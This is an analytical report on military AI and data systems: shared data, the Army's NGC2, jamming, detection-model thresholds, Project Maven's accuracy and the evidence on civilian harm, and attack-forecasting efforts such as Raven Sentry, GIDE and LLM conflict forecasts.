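Better links and shared formats help only with data that someone has put on a network. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco found that the US military has made significant progress over two decades in sharing sensor data and the positions of its own units. It has made much less progress in sharing data on ammunition stocks, truck availability, aircraft repairs and crew qualifications, which often stays in units' own spreadsheets. They therefore see data as a bigger obstacle than software.

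In their example, a target requires four cruise missiles of a particular type. The software finds a squadron with two available pilots and two suitable aircraft, each able to carry two of the missiles. It can't check whether the pilots are qualified to use that missile because the squadron keeps those records itself, so someone has to call and ask. The phone call about rockets in the invented launcher case had the same cause, and a faster satellite link would not have shortened it.

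Units keep such files to themselves because they worry that outsiders will misread the data, use it without knowing its limits, or find mistakes in it. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco suggest involving the people who keep the data in deciding how the software should use it. Orders alone have achieved little so far. A Pentagon review called for common data standards 20 years ago, and in January 2026 the defense secretary was still directing the services to open up their data.

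### Next Generation Command and Control

The US Army is rebuilding its part of this path as Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), which has four layers. The transport layer consists of radios and satellite terminals, and the infrastructure layer consists of servers and cloud computing. The data layer gives every program a common source of information, and the application layer contains the tools that soldiers use. According to GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026), the Army requested about $3.3 billion for NGC2 in fiscal 2026, with 89 per cent of it for the transport and infrastructure layers, which move and store data.

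The 4th Infantry Division tested the system in a series of exercises that began in August 2025. After one in early 2026, Army evaluators called the transport layer resilient and effective, although the exercise had not pushed it to full capacity. They deferred tests of the data layer over weak and broken links. In May the division practised under cyber and electromagnetic attack, according to DVIDS (2026), the US military's media service.

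The largest test took place in July 2026 at Fort Irwin in the California desert, where about 10,000 people took part over ten days. *Army's new battlefield command system ready to scale* (Terrill, 2026) quoted the division's commander, Major General Patrick Ellis, calling the system "functional but not optimized". *III Armored Corps receiving baseline NGC2 capabilities* (Lawrence, 2026) reported that some of the hardware had problems in the heat. These results suggest that the system can work for a whole division in the field, but they don't show how old a sighting was by the time a commander saw it.

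The Army has started to supply more units anyway. III Armored Corps is receiving the transport and infrastructure layers first, to replace a network that the Army began fielding in 2004, and will get the data and application layers later. The two test divisions use software from different companies, Anduril and Lockheed Martin. Army officials say they want every unit to have the same data capabilities whichever software it chooses. Williams (2026), in *Army aims to sync two divisions using next-gen C2 by year’s end*, reported that Anduril would lead the effort to connect two divisions.

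The Army hopes to equip 11 divisions and four corps with the system by the end of fiscal 2032. GAO found that the Army had no schedule showing which units would get it after fiscal 2027, and no estimate of the total cost. Old and new networks will therefore have to exchange data for years.

### Jammed and lost links

A jammer can slow a link long before it breaks it. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, showed that the highest rate at which a channel can carry data without errors is

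C = W × log₂(1 + S/N)

Here C is the rate in bits per second, W is the channel's width in hertz, and S/N is the strength of the signal divided by the strength of the noise. A 10-megahertz channel whose signal is as strong as the noise can carry at most 10 megabits per second. If a jammer makes the noise 100 times as strong, the limit falls to about 0.14 megabits per second. The 1-gigabyte image then takes at least 15 hours to send, while the 10-kilobyte detection takes just over half a second. Edge processing may therefore keep working under jamming that makes central processing useless.

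Real radios perform below this limit, and a strong enough jammer can stop them altogether. Units may also switch off their radios to avoid being found. Lawrence notes that in Ukraine even a small signal can bring a drone attack within minutes.

When a link fails, the last reports stay on the map. A map usually shows a moving object as a track, which is a symbol with a position, course and speed. When reports stop, some software freezes the symbol and some keeps moving it along its last known course. Either way, an old track can look current. If the example truck turns around just after the last report, then five minutes later it is more than three kilometres from the frozen symbol and almost seven from the moving one. Displays can reduce this risk by showing the time of the last observation and drawing a circle around the track that grows as the observation ages.

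Headquarters that lose contact with each other also end up with different pictures of the battlefield. Suppose a brigade loses its link to the division at 14:02 and sees a launcher leave a farm at 14:05. The division's map still shows the launcher at the farm, so the division may send an aircraft there. When the link returns, the software may show one launcher as two, or replace a new sighting with an older one that arrived later. To merge the pictures correctly, the software needs the time of each observation, and the units' clocks have to agree.

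Commanders prepare for lost contact by deciding in advance what subordinates may do alone. The Pentagon's 12 functions for CJADC2 include managing this authority and issuing mission-type orders, which state the aim and leave the method to the subordinate. For example, a brigade might let a battalion that has been out of contact for ten minutes attack any launcher its own drone is watching, but forbid it to attack buildings. The battalion can see whether the launcher is still there, but it can't check whether headquarters has just added a building to the list of protected sites or whether a friendly aircraft is about to cross the area, so even attacking the launcher is riskier than usual.

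### Ukraine's Delta and its artillery software

Ukraine connected its sensors during a war, largely with commercial equipment. Volunteers from a drone reconnaissance group started the Delta system, and the defence ministry later took it over. Delta puts drone video, satellite images and reports from soldiers and civilians on a shared map, which users can open on ordinary laptops, tablets and phones. With separate artillery programs such as Kropyva and GIS Arta, a drone operator marks a target and the software sends its coordinates to gunners, who calculate how to aim. GIS Arta can also suggest which guns are best placed to fire.

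The best-known figure comes from press reports in 2022 that GIS Arta had cut the time needed to direct artillery onto a target from about 20 minutes to one. This is best treated as a claim for the software rather than the result of a controlled trial, and it is not the usual time from sighting to explosion. A crew hiding its gun from drones may need several minutes to uncover, load and aim it, and a shell fired at a target more than 20 kilometres away then spends about a minute in the air. If those steps take five minutes in all, cutting the coordination from 20 minutes to one reduces the total from 25 minutes to six, which is still a large gain when the target is a gun that moves after firing a few rounds.

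Software could not make up for a shortage of shells. In the winter of 2023–24, when US aid was held up in Congress, Ukrainian gunners had to ration ammunition and could not fire at every target they saw. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco expect US Army artillery to run out of ammunition sooner, too, if software helps it fire faster and resupply doesn't keep up.

Ukraine's network also depends heavily on Starlink, SpaceX's commercial satellite internet service. When Starlink failed worldwide for about two and a half hours in July 2025, Robert Brovdi, the commander of Ukraine's drone forces, said it was down along the entire front and that units had carried out missions without video feeds.

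## Detecting objects and building a shared picture

Satellites and drones collect far more imagery than people can search. In 2022 an executive at Maxar, a commercial satellite company, told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's images. A detection model can do most of the searching, but people then spend time checking its false alarms.

### From pixels to a label

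Developers train a detection model on images in which people have drawn boxes around objects and named them. The model is a neural network, a long calculation with millions of adjustable numbers. During training, a program compares the network's boxes and names with the human ones and adjusts the numbers to reduce the difference.

The software first cuts a large image into overlapping tiles, because the network accepts only images of a limited size. For each tile, the network calculates many possible boxes, each with a score between 0 and 1 for every type of object, such as launcher, tanker or bus. Several boxes often cover the same truck. The software keeps the box with the highest score and deletes others that overlap it heavily, which occasionally removes the box for a second truck parked close to the first. It then discards every box that scores below a threshold someone has chosen, and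 the remaining boxes become alerts.

The software puts an alert on a map by converting its position in the image into coordinates, using the camera's location and angle and the height of the ground. Small errors in the angle cause larger errors in the coordinates as distance increases. If a camera 10 kilometres away points a tenth of a degree off its recorded direction, the coordinates will be wrong by at least 17 metres, which may be enough to show a launcher in the neighbouring yard.

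The label also depends on how much detail the image contains. A 12-metre truck is 40 pixels long if each pixel covers 30 centimetres, but four pixels long if each covers three metres. Four pixels may be enough to detect a vehicle, but probably not to tell a launcher from a tanker.

When a detection model gives a label a score of 0.87, the label doesn't necessarily have an 87 per cent chance of being right. Developers can test the model on images whose contents they know and rescale the scores to match how often the labels are correct. The rescaled scores are reliable only if the area under surveillance has a similar mix of objects to the test images.

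### Why the alert threshold is also a decision about time

Suppose a region contains 100,000 vehicles and similar objects, of which 100 are launchers. At its current threshold, the model detects 90 per cent of the launchers and raises a false alarm for 1 per cent of everything else. It produces 90 true alerts and 999 false ones. If each alert takes two minutes to check, one analyst needs about 36 hours to check them all.

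Only 8 per cent of these alerts are correct. If the developers had tested the same model on 50 launchers and 50 other vehicles, about 99 per cent of its alerts would have been correct. The model performs equally well in both cases, but launchers are much rarer in the region. The share of launchers among all the objects is called the base rate.

Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but misses more launchers. Suppose a stricter setting detects 70 per cent of the launchers and raises false alarms for 0.1 per cent of other objects. The analyst then gets 70 true alerts and 100 false ones, which take less than six hours to check. The model misses 20 more launchers, but fewer launchers drive away before anyone looks at the alert.

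The table shows how many launchers would still be in place when an analyst checked them. It assumes that all the alerts arrive together, that analysts check them in random order without making mistakes, and that launchers leave at random times after an average stay of an hour.

| Threshold (invented figures) | Alerts | One analyst | Ten analysts | 100 analysts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1,089 | 2 launchers | 24 launchers | 75 launchers |
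| High | 170 | 12 launchers | 53 launchers | 68 launchers |

The high threshold finds more launchers in time with one or ten analysts, but the low threshold is better with 100, because they can clear all of its alerts in 22 minutes. The best setting therefore depends on how many people are available and how long targets stay in place. A low threshold also suits a search for bridges, which will still be there after 36 hours.

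Analysts could instead check the highest-scoring alerts first, which would give them the benefit of the high threshold, and work through the weaker alerts afterwards. But if new alerts keep arriving, analysts may never reach the low-scoring ones, so the number of analysts sets the threshold in practice. Well-camouflaged launchers are likely to be among the alerts that nobody opens.

### Matching reports from several sensors

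A second sensor can remove most of the false alarms. Suppose a radar also detects 90 per cent of launchers and raises false alarms for 1 per cent of other objects, and its errors are unrelated to the camera's. If the software requires both sensors to agree, the low threshold leaves 81 true alerts and about ten false ones, so 89 per cent of the alerts are launchers. One analyst can check them all in three hours.

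First, the software has to work out which reports concern the same object. It converts them to the same coordinates and compares their times and positions. If measurement error and movement could explain the distance between two reported positions, the reports may concern the same object.

A wrong timestamp can make the software merge two vehicles into one or split one into two. For example, a camera locates a truck at 14:04 and a radar locates a vehicle 500 metres away at 14:05. Both reports could describe the same truck, because a truck travelling at 40 kilometres an hour covers 667 metres in a minute. If the radar observation also dates from 14:04, the reports almost certainly describe two vehicles.

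If the software merges reports of different objects, it could attach a launcher's radio signal to a nearby fuel tanker. If it treats reports of one launcher as separate objects, a commander could send two aircraft after it. In a convoy, several ways of pairing the reports may be plausible. The software can choose the best overall fit, but if the map shows only that result, the people using it can't see how uncertain the match is.

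The two sensors are also much less useful together if the same thing misleads both. A metal decoy with the right shape may look like a launcher on both camera and radar. Reports can appear independent when they are not. If two agencies each report a launcher from the same satellite image, software that treats the reports as separate evidence could raise the estimated chance of a launcher from 8 per cent to 89 per cent without any new information. To prevent this, the software has to record the original observation behind each report.

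If the software requires the sensors to agree, it also has to wait for the slower one, whose report came five minutes late in the hypothetical launcher example. The software could instead show the camera's alert immediately, mark it as unconfirmed and update it later.

### What the analyst can confirm

In Maven, a detection appears as a yellow box on a satellite image or live drone video, and an analyst confirms or rejects the label. The analyst can check the detection against older images of the same place and reports from other sensors, or ask for another look. Developers can use these decisions to improve the model, but analysts who review only alerts learn about false alarms and very little about objects the model missed, such as launchers. To estimate how many it misses, someone has to search a sample of images that produced no alerts.

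Even a correct label may not show whether an object is a lawful target. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) describes a strike during the 2019 raid in Syria on the compound of Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Maven detected a vehicle that US observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack that killed two men and blew off the right arm of a third, Barakat. He said that they were farm labourers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. The label "vehicle" was correct, so if Barakat's account is true, the fatal mistake was about who was inside.

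### Inside the Maven Smart System

Project Maven began in 2017, when Deputy Defense Secretary Bob Work set up a team to bring AI into military operations. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir became the main contractor. The project produces detection models, among other things, and a platform called the Maven Smart System displays their results alongside data from many other sources.

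Much of the targeting software came out of Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises run by the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes a 90-day cycle in which developers changed the software, soldiers tried it in an exercise, and both groups decided what to fix. Without Maven, the Army staffs who coordinate artillery and air strikes had no easy access to satellite images.

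A user selects a detection on the map. The software ranks the aircraft and other weapons that could attack it, and the user compares their distance, fuel needs and time to strike. The request to attack then goes up the chain of command for approval. After the attack, the user can watch the results through the same sensors. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said in March 2026 that staff had previously used eight or nine systems for this process and moved detections between them by hand. Newer versions of Maven also include language models that can look for patterns across thousands of detections and propose plans.

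Combining these steps saves time, but a shared picture also spreads mistakes. If an analyst wrongly confirms a tanker as a launcher, every headquarters using the shared map may see a launcher.

The number of people who could see such a mistake has grown quickly. One contract extended Maven to thousands of users at five commands (Albon, 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*). The system had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). Many of them may not work on targeting, since the Pentagon also uses Maven for logistics, readiness and budgeting (Edwards, 2026, *Cameron Stanley*). In October the Marine Corps told units at every level to give authorised personnel their own accounts (Vincent, 2026, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*).

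On 9 March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the Pentagon to make the platform a programme of record (an approved programme with an established place in the budget) by the end of September. According to DefenseScoop (2026), Palantir had said in 2024 that Project Maven already had this status at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite imagery. Prior (2026), in *Palantir Technologies*, reported in October that the Smart System now had this status too, but the article was written for investors and cited no official document.

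In his memo, Feinberg also promised rigorous testing and clear responsibility for performance, Bloomberg (2026) reported. He moved oversight of the platform to the Pentagon's AI office, since renamed the Super Intelligence Office. Vincent (2026) reports in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that experts have urged the renamed office to tell the public more about its work, as its predecessor did.

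### The comparison of 20 people with 2,000

The claim that 20 people using Maven did the work of 2,000 comes from Probasco's study of how the 18th Airborne Corps and its contractors built the system. She and her colleagues interviewed members of the corps, Pentagon officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024. They also watched one development exercise.

Probasco writes that the corps showed it could match the performance of a cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that many people regard as the most efficient targeting cell in US military history. She deliberately left out details of how the Army uses Maven because the system was in operation, so it is unclear whether "performance" meant targets per hour, time per target or something else.

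The conditions were also very different. Scarlet Dragon exercises start with simulations and end with units firing at practice targets, whereas the 2003 cell worked during a war, with civilians nearby and an enemy trying to hide. It is unclear, too, who counted as staff. The 20 people in the corps's cell relied on software from at least 21 companies and on satellites that other people operated. If the 2,000 included similar support workers, the ratio overstates the labour saved.

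A large reduction in staff is still plausible, because Maven highlights images for analysts and passes requests between offices, which staff used to do by hand. But the comparison doesn't include the time from observation to order or an accuracy rate, so 20 people could handle as many targets as 2,000 while making more mistakes.

Later versions of the claim are stronger. Frank Whitworth, then the director of NGA, said that the 20-person team had outperformed the 2003 cell, according to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026). Probasco said that Army leaders hoped to achieve 1,000 targeting decisions an hour, but in Airwars' account of Whitworth's 2025 speech, Maven could already achieve that rate.

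If 20 people made 1,000 decisions an hour, each decision would get 72 seconds of one person's time. That may be enough to reject an obvious bus as a target, but it is very little time to find out who has been using a building. Both would count as decisions, because the goal includes rejected targets.

A fair test would give the same targets and decoys to a team with Maven and a team without it. Observers who knew the right answers could count each team's correct choices, false alarms and missed targets, and measure the time from the original observation to each decision.

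### How accurate the models are

Bloomberg reported in 2024 that Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, and that its accuracy could fall below 30 per cent in bad conditions such as snow. Later accounts link the below-30 figure to other conditions. Airwars gives it for deserts such as western Iraq, where weather can abruptly change the landscape. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives it for the first generation of models in new terrain, where accuracy was sometimes below 10 per cent, and traces the figures to *Project Maven*, a 2026 book by the journalist Katrina Manson.

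A single accuracy figure can be misleading because it combines missed targets with false alarms. In the example with 100,000 objects, a model that never raised an alert would classify 99.9 per cent of them correctly but find no launchers.

The comparison with analysts also leaves out time. One person spending two minutes on each of the 100,000 objects would need more than 3,300 hours. A model less accurate than a person can therefore still be very useful if it reduces the search to 36 hours of checking, though much less so if staff skip the checking.

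These figures are too old to describe the models in use now. CSIS reports that Maven's performance has improved dramatically since the Scarlet Dragon comparison, but its evidence is about speed. An unnamed NGA official told Manson that computer vision had made targeting ten times as fast and that language models made it five times faster again. Other recent official figures cover the number of users and targets. None show how many of the current models' labels are wrong, so the public can't tell how far accuracy has improved.

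### Unfamiliar terrain, camouflage and decoys

Detection models work best on images similar to their training data. Snow can cover the edges of a vehicle, and a model trained mostly on desert images may have had no examples of trucks half-hidden by trees. Airwars reports that Maven had mixed results in Ukraine, where the United States supplied a basic version after Russia's 2022 invasion, and that snow, dense foliage and decoys are known problems for it.

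Developers can often fix such weaknesses if someone notices them. Soldiers in the 18th Airborne Corps saw that one algorithm performed worse when the weather changed, and they worked with its developers to improve it. Weaknesses are harder to notice in a war if the model stops raising alerts, because an area full of missed vehicles then looks empty. Retraining on classified images also requires secure computers. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, said in September 2026 that computing power was one of the department's biggest challenges and that it could not use commercial data centres for this work.

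Camouflage makes the model miss real targets. If netting cut the detection rate in the earlier example from 90 per cent to 45, analysts would receive alerts for 45 launchers and none for the other 55. Lowering the threshold might detect some of those, but would also increase false alarms.

Decoys cause most of their delay after analysts have reviewed the model's detections. If the enemy set out 100 decoys that looked exactly like launchers, the model would flag about 90 of them, which would increase the analysts' workload by only 8 per cent. But if the analysts couldn't tell the decoys from the launchers either, half of the targets they passed on would be fake, and aircraft would waste time and weapons on them.

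A longer look may expose a decoy, because a real launcher has a crew, gives off engine heat, and leaves tracks when it moves. But if a drone has to watch for ten minutes to see these signs, a real launcher has ten more minutes to fire. A careful enemy can also fake some of the signs by heating a decoy or driving a truck around it. AI may be most useful here for comparing images taken over several days, because analysts can run that comparison before the launcher becomes an urgent target.

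### Early Maven use in Somalia

Manson reports that US forces in Somalia began using Maven in December 2017 at Baledogle airbase. In November 2026 The Intercept and Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, published an analysis comparing alleged US strikes in the country in the two years before and after that date. The figures below come from Bot Mutiny's summary, except for deaths per strike, which are calculated from those figures.

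| Alleged US strikes in Somalia | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Share of strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

The minimum death toll more than tripled, largely because there were more strikes. At the earlier rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The other 19 deaths reflect a higher toll per strike, which a few especially deadly attacks could explain. The share of strikes that harmed civilians also rose, but the earlier figure represents only about nine strikes, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

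The increase in strikes is consistent with Maven's purpose of finding more targets faster, but US policy changed at about the same time. In March 2017 President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". His administration loosened the rules that had required near certainty that the target was present and that the strike would not harm civilians. It also let lower-ranking commanders approve strikes, and the military made more use of private contractors. These changes could have increased both strikes and civilian deaths without AI. The new rules also applied for about nine months of the "before" period, which makes the comparison less clear.

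The death tolls are uncertain. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* counts between 91 and 167 civilian deaths since 2007 in incidents that US forces have confirmed or that at least two credible sources reported. It counts another 89 to 98 in incidents with weaker evidence. By February 2020, US Africa Command had acknowledged only two civilian casualties from more than a decade of operations, according to The Intercept (2020). This disagreement affects the comparison mainly if the quality of reporting changed between the two periods.

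The analysis gives reason to doubt claims that early use of Maven made strikes safer for civilians. It doesn't show that Maven caused the additional deaths, and The Intercept acknowledges that other factors contributed. A Palantir spokesperson replied that Maven's technology is critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war". The article includes no response from the Pentagon.

A better study would compare strikes that used Maven with similar strikes that did not, but the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used it and may not always know. After US strikes on more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria in February 2024, Central Command's chief technology officer said that computer vision had helped find targets. The military later accepted that one of the strikes had killed a 20-year-old student, Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi. When Airwars asked about his death, a spokesperson first said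 there was no indication that AI had played any part, then said the command had "no way of knowing" whether the strike that killed him was one of those the officer had described.

NGA now attaches a standard notice to AI-generated intelligence products. If that notice, the model's score and the analyst's decision all stayed in a target's file through to the strike, investigators could compare error rates with and without AI.

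## Forecasting what an opponent will do

A good forecast can give a commander time to prepare before the enemy attacks. But forecasts are harder to check than the labels a detection model gives to objects already in front of a camera, because an analyst who doubts a label can look again. A predicted attack may never happen, since the people planning it can change their minds, and nobody can be sure the forecast was right until the period it covers is over, when it is too late to use.

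### From past attacks to a probability

Developers divide the map into places, such as districts, and time into periods, such as two days. For each place and period in the past, they record what people could have known beforehand and whether an attack followed. The record may include recent attacks nearby, vehicle movements in satellite images, the volume of radio and phone signals, the weather, religious and political dates, and social media posts. They then train a model on this record to find the combinations that came before attacks unusually often. Given today's data, the model estimates the probability of an attack in each place, such as a 12 per cent chance of an attack on a district centre within 48 hours.

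When a well-calibrated model gives a 12 per cent chance of an attack, attacks follow about 12 of every 100 such forecasts. The probability also depends on how large an area and how long a period the forecast covers. If insurgents attack a district at random, once every 50 days on average, the chance of an attack is about 4 per cent over two days and 45 per cent over 30. A forecast of an attack somewhere in the province this month may be almost certain to come true, but a commander can't use it to decide which post to reinforce.

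Some simpler warning software measures the normal activity at a place and raises an alert when that activity changes. The change may or may not mean that an attack is coming.

In both cases an analyst usually checks the alert, compares it with other intelligence and writes a warning, which a duty officer passes to the commander. The commander may be told only that an attack is possible, even if the alert gave a 12 per cent chance of one within 48 hours.

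Forecasting from past data works best for events that happen often. An insurgency may have carried out thousands of attacks, while a country may have launched only one or two invasions in living memory. CSET warns that data about war is scarce and that deception and gaps in sensor coverage skew it. In such cases, CSET suggests, traditional intelligence methods can be more valuable because they draw on a richer understanding of context.

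Human analysts can also rely too heavily on the past. In the year before Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, US analysts repeatedly judged that Iraq was unlikely to start a war soon. *Improving CIA Analytic Performance* (Davis, 2002) says they assumed Iraq needed several years to recover from its war with Iran and rarely examined that assumption. The CIA later taught its analysts to state the assumptions behind a forecast and list early signs that the forecast needed revising. A model trained on Iraq's past behaviour could have made the same mistake, and its assumption would have been harder to find.

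### Lead time

Lead time is the time between a warning's arrival and the attack. The warning can help only if

lead time > time to decide + time to act

Suppose a brigade learns at 18:00 that insurgents will probably attack an outpost at 06:00. The staff need three hours to decide what to do and reinforcements need ten hours to get there, so the reinforcements would arrive at 07:00, an hour too late. Moving the outpost's fuel and ammunition into shelters takes only two hours and would be finished by 23:00. Whether a warning comes in time therefore depends on the response. If the brigade had agreed in advance to send reinforcements after any such warning, and needed only half an hour to confirm the order, the reinforcements would arrive at 04:30.

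Forecasts rarely give an exact hour. A forecast of an attack within "the next 48 hours" doesn't guarantee any lead time, because the attack could come in the first hour.

Slow delivery also uses up lead time. During the 2026 war against Iran, US Air Force special operations crews needed Top Secret intelligence about threats to their aircraft. Lieutenant General Michael Conley, who leads the command, told senators that people would have taken 20 to 30 minutes to get it to a cockpit or a drone's control station. *AI tool has 'saved a lot of aircraft' in Epic Fury* (Seck, 2026) reports that a small team used AI tools to convert the data to the lower Secret level and deliver it within two to three seconds. A drone flying at 370 kilometres an hour covers about 150 kilometres in 25 minutes, which could take it into range of a missile battery that analysts had already found. Conley said the command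 had data indicating that the tool had saved "a lot of aircraft", but Seck's report gives no number. The tool delivers intelligence faster but does not forecast what Iran will do.

### When a warning is worth acting on

Weather forecasters use a simple rule for deciding when to take precautions, known as the cost-loss rule:

act if probability > cost of acting ÷ loss that acting would prevent

Suppose that doubling the guard at an outpost does 10 points of harm through cancelled patrols and lost sleep, but would prevent 50 points of harm if an attack came. The commander should double the guard whenever the chance of an attack is above 20 per cent. Withdrawing the garrison does 40 points of harm and would prevent 90, so it is worth considering only above 44 per cent. A warning that puts the chance of an attack at 30 per cent therefore justifies doubling the guard but not withdrawing, even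 though the attack will probably not come.

The rule compares each measure with doing nothing. At 60 per cent, both pass, but doubling the guard gains 20 points on average and withdrawing gains 14. Withdrawing is better only above 75 per cent.

The rule also assumes that the precaution doesn't change what the enemy does. If the enemy mistakes a mobilisation for preparations to attack, it may strike first. This danger is greatest with warnings of nuclear attack.

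A more accurate forecast can be worth less than an earlier one, because the value of a warning depends on what people can still do when it arrives. In an invented example that ignores the downsides of acting, one warning arrives 48 hours ahead, is right 60 per cent of the time, and leaves enough time to prevent 90 per cent of the loss. On average, it averts 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 of the loss. A second warning arrives 12 hours ahead and is right 80 per cent of the time, but leaves time to prevent only 40 per cent of the loss. It averts 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 on average, and would avert only 0.40 even if it were always right.

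Including the cost of responding could reverse the result, because a unit that responds earlier has to stay on alert for longer. If the early response costs more than the late one by over 0.22 of the loss, the later warning is better. A commander who expects both warnings can take cheap, reversible steps after the first and wait for the second before taking expensive ones.

Jack Davis of the CIA's training school for analysts wrote in *Strategic Warning* (2003) that the ultimate goal of warning is to "maximize damage limitation not predictive accuracy". In an earlier paper, he explained that officials usually have too little time left to act if analysts wait for hard evidence, but may not believe a warning given without it.

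### Raven Sentry

The US military tried to forecast attacks in Afghanistan with a system called Raven Sentry. Intelligence officers at the US-led headquarters in Kabul began the project in 2019, when they were losing sources because of troop cuts and base closures. They worked with a commercial software company and used unclassified data, which made it easier for outside engineers to take part.

The developers trained the system on databases of past insurgent attacks, some going back to the Soviet war of the 1980s, because insurgents often returned to the same places at the same time of year. The system combined this history with weather, calendar events, news reports, social media and commercial satellite images. Attacks were more likely, for example, when the temperature was above 4°C, there was little moonlight and it was not raining. When enough warning signs appeared around a district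 or provincial centre, the system alerted analysts. The alert did not require anyone to act, but analysts could then examine the place using other intelligence sources.

Thomas Spahr, an Army intelligence officer who served at the headquarters, later wrote that the system had reached about 70 per cent accuracy by October 2020. He considered it comparable in accuracy to human analysts but much faster. According to press accounts, the figure meant that when the system rated an attack 80 to 90 per cent likely, its highest rating, an attack followed 70 per cent of the time.

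The system was overconfident by that definition, but a commander who knew this could read its top rating as a 70 per cent chance of an attack. That would still justify any precaution whose drawbacks amounted to less than 70 per cent of the loss it would prevent. But the figure covers only the strongest warnings. It doesn't show how many attacks came without one, how much lead time the warnings gave, or whether troops who received them suffered fewer losses.

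The project ended when US forces left Afghanistan in August 2021. It had run for less than two years, so there was little time to find out whether the Taliban would change their habits in response.

### The Global Information Dominance Experiments

US Northern Command, which defends North America, had a more ambitious aim: to detect Russian or Chinese preparations for an attack early enough to deter it. Colonel Matthew Strohmeyer, who planned the first three Global Information Dominance Experiments (GIDE), told Air Force Magazine that software might report that the number of vehicles at an enemy bomber base had changed over 24 hours. An analyst would then look at the base and check other intelligence.

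The first experiment, in December 2020, was a table-top exercise in which several commands saw the same alerts at the same time. The software drew on old satellite images and data from past events. The second, in March 2021, involved all 11 US combatant commands and tested three decision aids, called Cosmos, Lattice and Gaia, alongside a live air defence exercise, according to NORAD and USNORTHCOM's *U.S. Northern Command executes the second in a series* (2021). For the third, in July 2021, planners gathered early signs from 120 days of real geopolitical events, and leaders used AI to review possible responses.

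General Glen VanHerck, the head of Northern Command, said the software had cut the commander's decision cycle from days to minutes in some instances, according to Defense One's *AI Gives ‘Days of Advanced’ Warning in Recent NORTHCOM Networked Warfare Experiment* (2021). He also told reporters that the tools gave him "the ability to see days in advance".

His explanation in The War Zone's *The Pentagon Is Experimenting With Using Artificial Intelligence* (2021) was less dramatic. Software could now examine within minutes a satellite image that an analyst might never have looked at in the past. If an enemy needs a week to prepare an attack and the software spots the preparations on the first day, the commander gains days of warning without anyone predicting the future. This could be very useful, but only if the enemy's preparations are visible.

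The experiments showed that the commands could share data and alerts and plan a response together, but not how often the warnings would be right. The War Zone described the third experiment as analysing data in real time, but Colonel David Morgan of Northern Command later told Air Force Magazine that the first three had mainly used historical data. Developers who already know that a crisis occurred can easily find a change that came before it, but they also need to count how often the same change occurred and no crisis followed. NORAD and USNORTHCOM's official account of the third experiment, *NORAD, USNORTHCOM lead 3rd Global Information Dominance Experiment*, mentions "earlier indications and warnings" but gives no count of correct warnings, false alarms or missed events.

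Morgan said that the fourth experiment, planned for spring 2022, would apply the tools in real time. The Pentagon's AI office later took over the series, and officials told GAO that 12 events had taken place by 2025, using live data, and had been generally successful. The successes in GAO's report were handling more targets and checking supply plans faster, neither of which measures whether a forecast came true.

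### Forecasts tested in 2025 and 2026

Academic researchers have tested conflict forecasts more openly. The Violence & Impacts Early-Warning System (VIEWS) ran a challenge in which teams forecast the number of battle deaths in each country for each month from July 2024 to June 2025. *Forecasting Densities of Fatalities from State-based Conflicts using Observed Markov Models* (2024) explains that teams had to submit a range of outcomes with probabilities. The organisers scored the forecasts as the real figures came in, so teams could not adjust their models to fit known outcomes. Militaries could test their own systems the same way and keep the results secret if necessary.

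Forecasts for smaller areas are more useful to a commander but harder to get right. *The geometry of conflict* (2026) compares two models, VIEWS and ShapeFinder, on the Kenya–Somalia border in the first half of 2023, using map squares about 55 kilometres across. VIEWS forecast more than seven deaths in each of 19 squares, and ShapeFinder forecast that many in each of eight. Seven squares actually had that many, so at least 12 of the VIEWS warnings were false. A force that tried to cover all 19 squares would have had to spread over about 58,000 square kilometres. The VIEWS forecast also looked much like a blurred map of the previous year's deaths, which local commanders would already have known about. This is a single example from a paper promoting a different method, so it doesn't show which model is better overall.

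Language models can combine such statistics with written evidence. In *What Drives LLM Self-Reflection*, Nemkova and Indukuri (2026) gave two models, Llama 3.3 and GPT-4o, 60 days of data on conflicts in Sudan, Ethiopia, Somalia, Myanmar and Ukraine. The models had to forecast whether deaths over the next 14 days would exceed the recent two-week level by more than 30 per cent. Deaths rose by that much in 65 of the 310 test cases, or 21 per cent.

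In the main experiment, Llama either answered at once or reviewed its first answer. In the most successful version, it named the main source of uncertainty and then took a step to address it, such as comparing sources that disagreed. The number of cases below is calculated from the paper's scores.

| Method | Escalations found, out of 65 | False alarms | Share of alarms that were right | F1 score |
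|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, answering at once | 25 | 90 | 22% | 0.28 |
| Llama, after the most successful review | 44 | 123 | 26% | 0.38 |
| Forecasting escalation every time | 65 | 245 | 21% | 0.35 |

The F1 score combines the share of escalations found with the share of alarms that were correct. When Llama answered immediately, its alarms were correct barely more often than random ones. The review helped, especially in Myanmar, where the first answers had found no escalations. But Llama's F1 score after the review was only slightly higher than that of a rule that always forecast escalation, and the difference could be due to chance.

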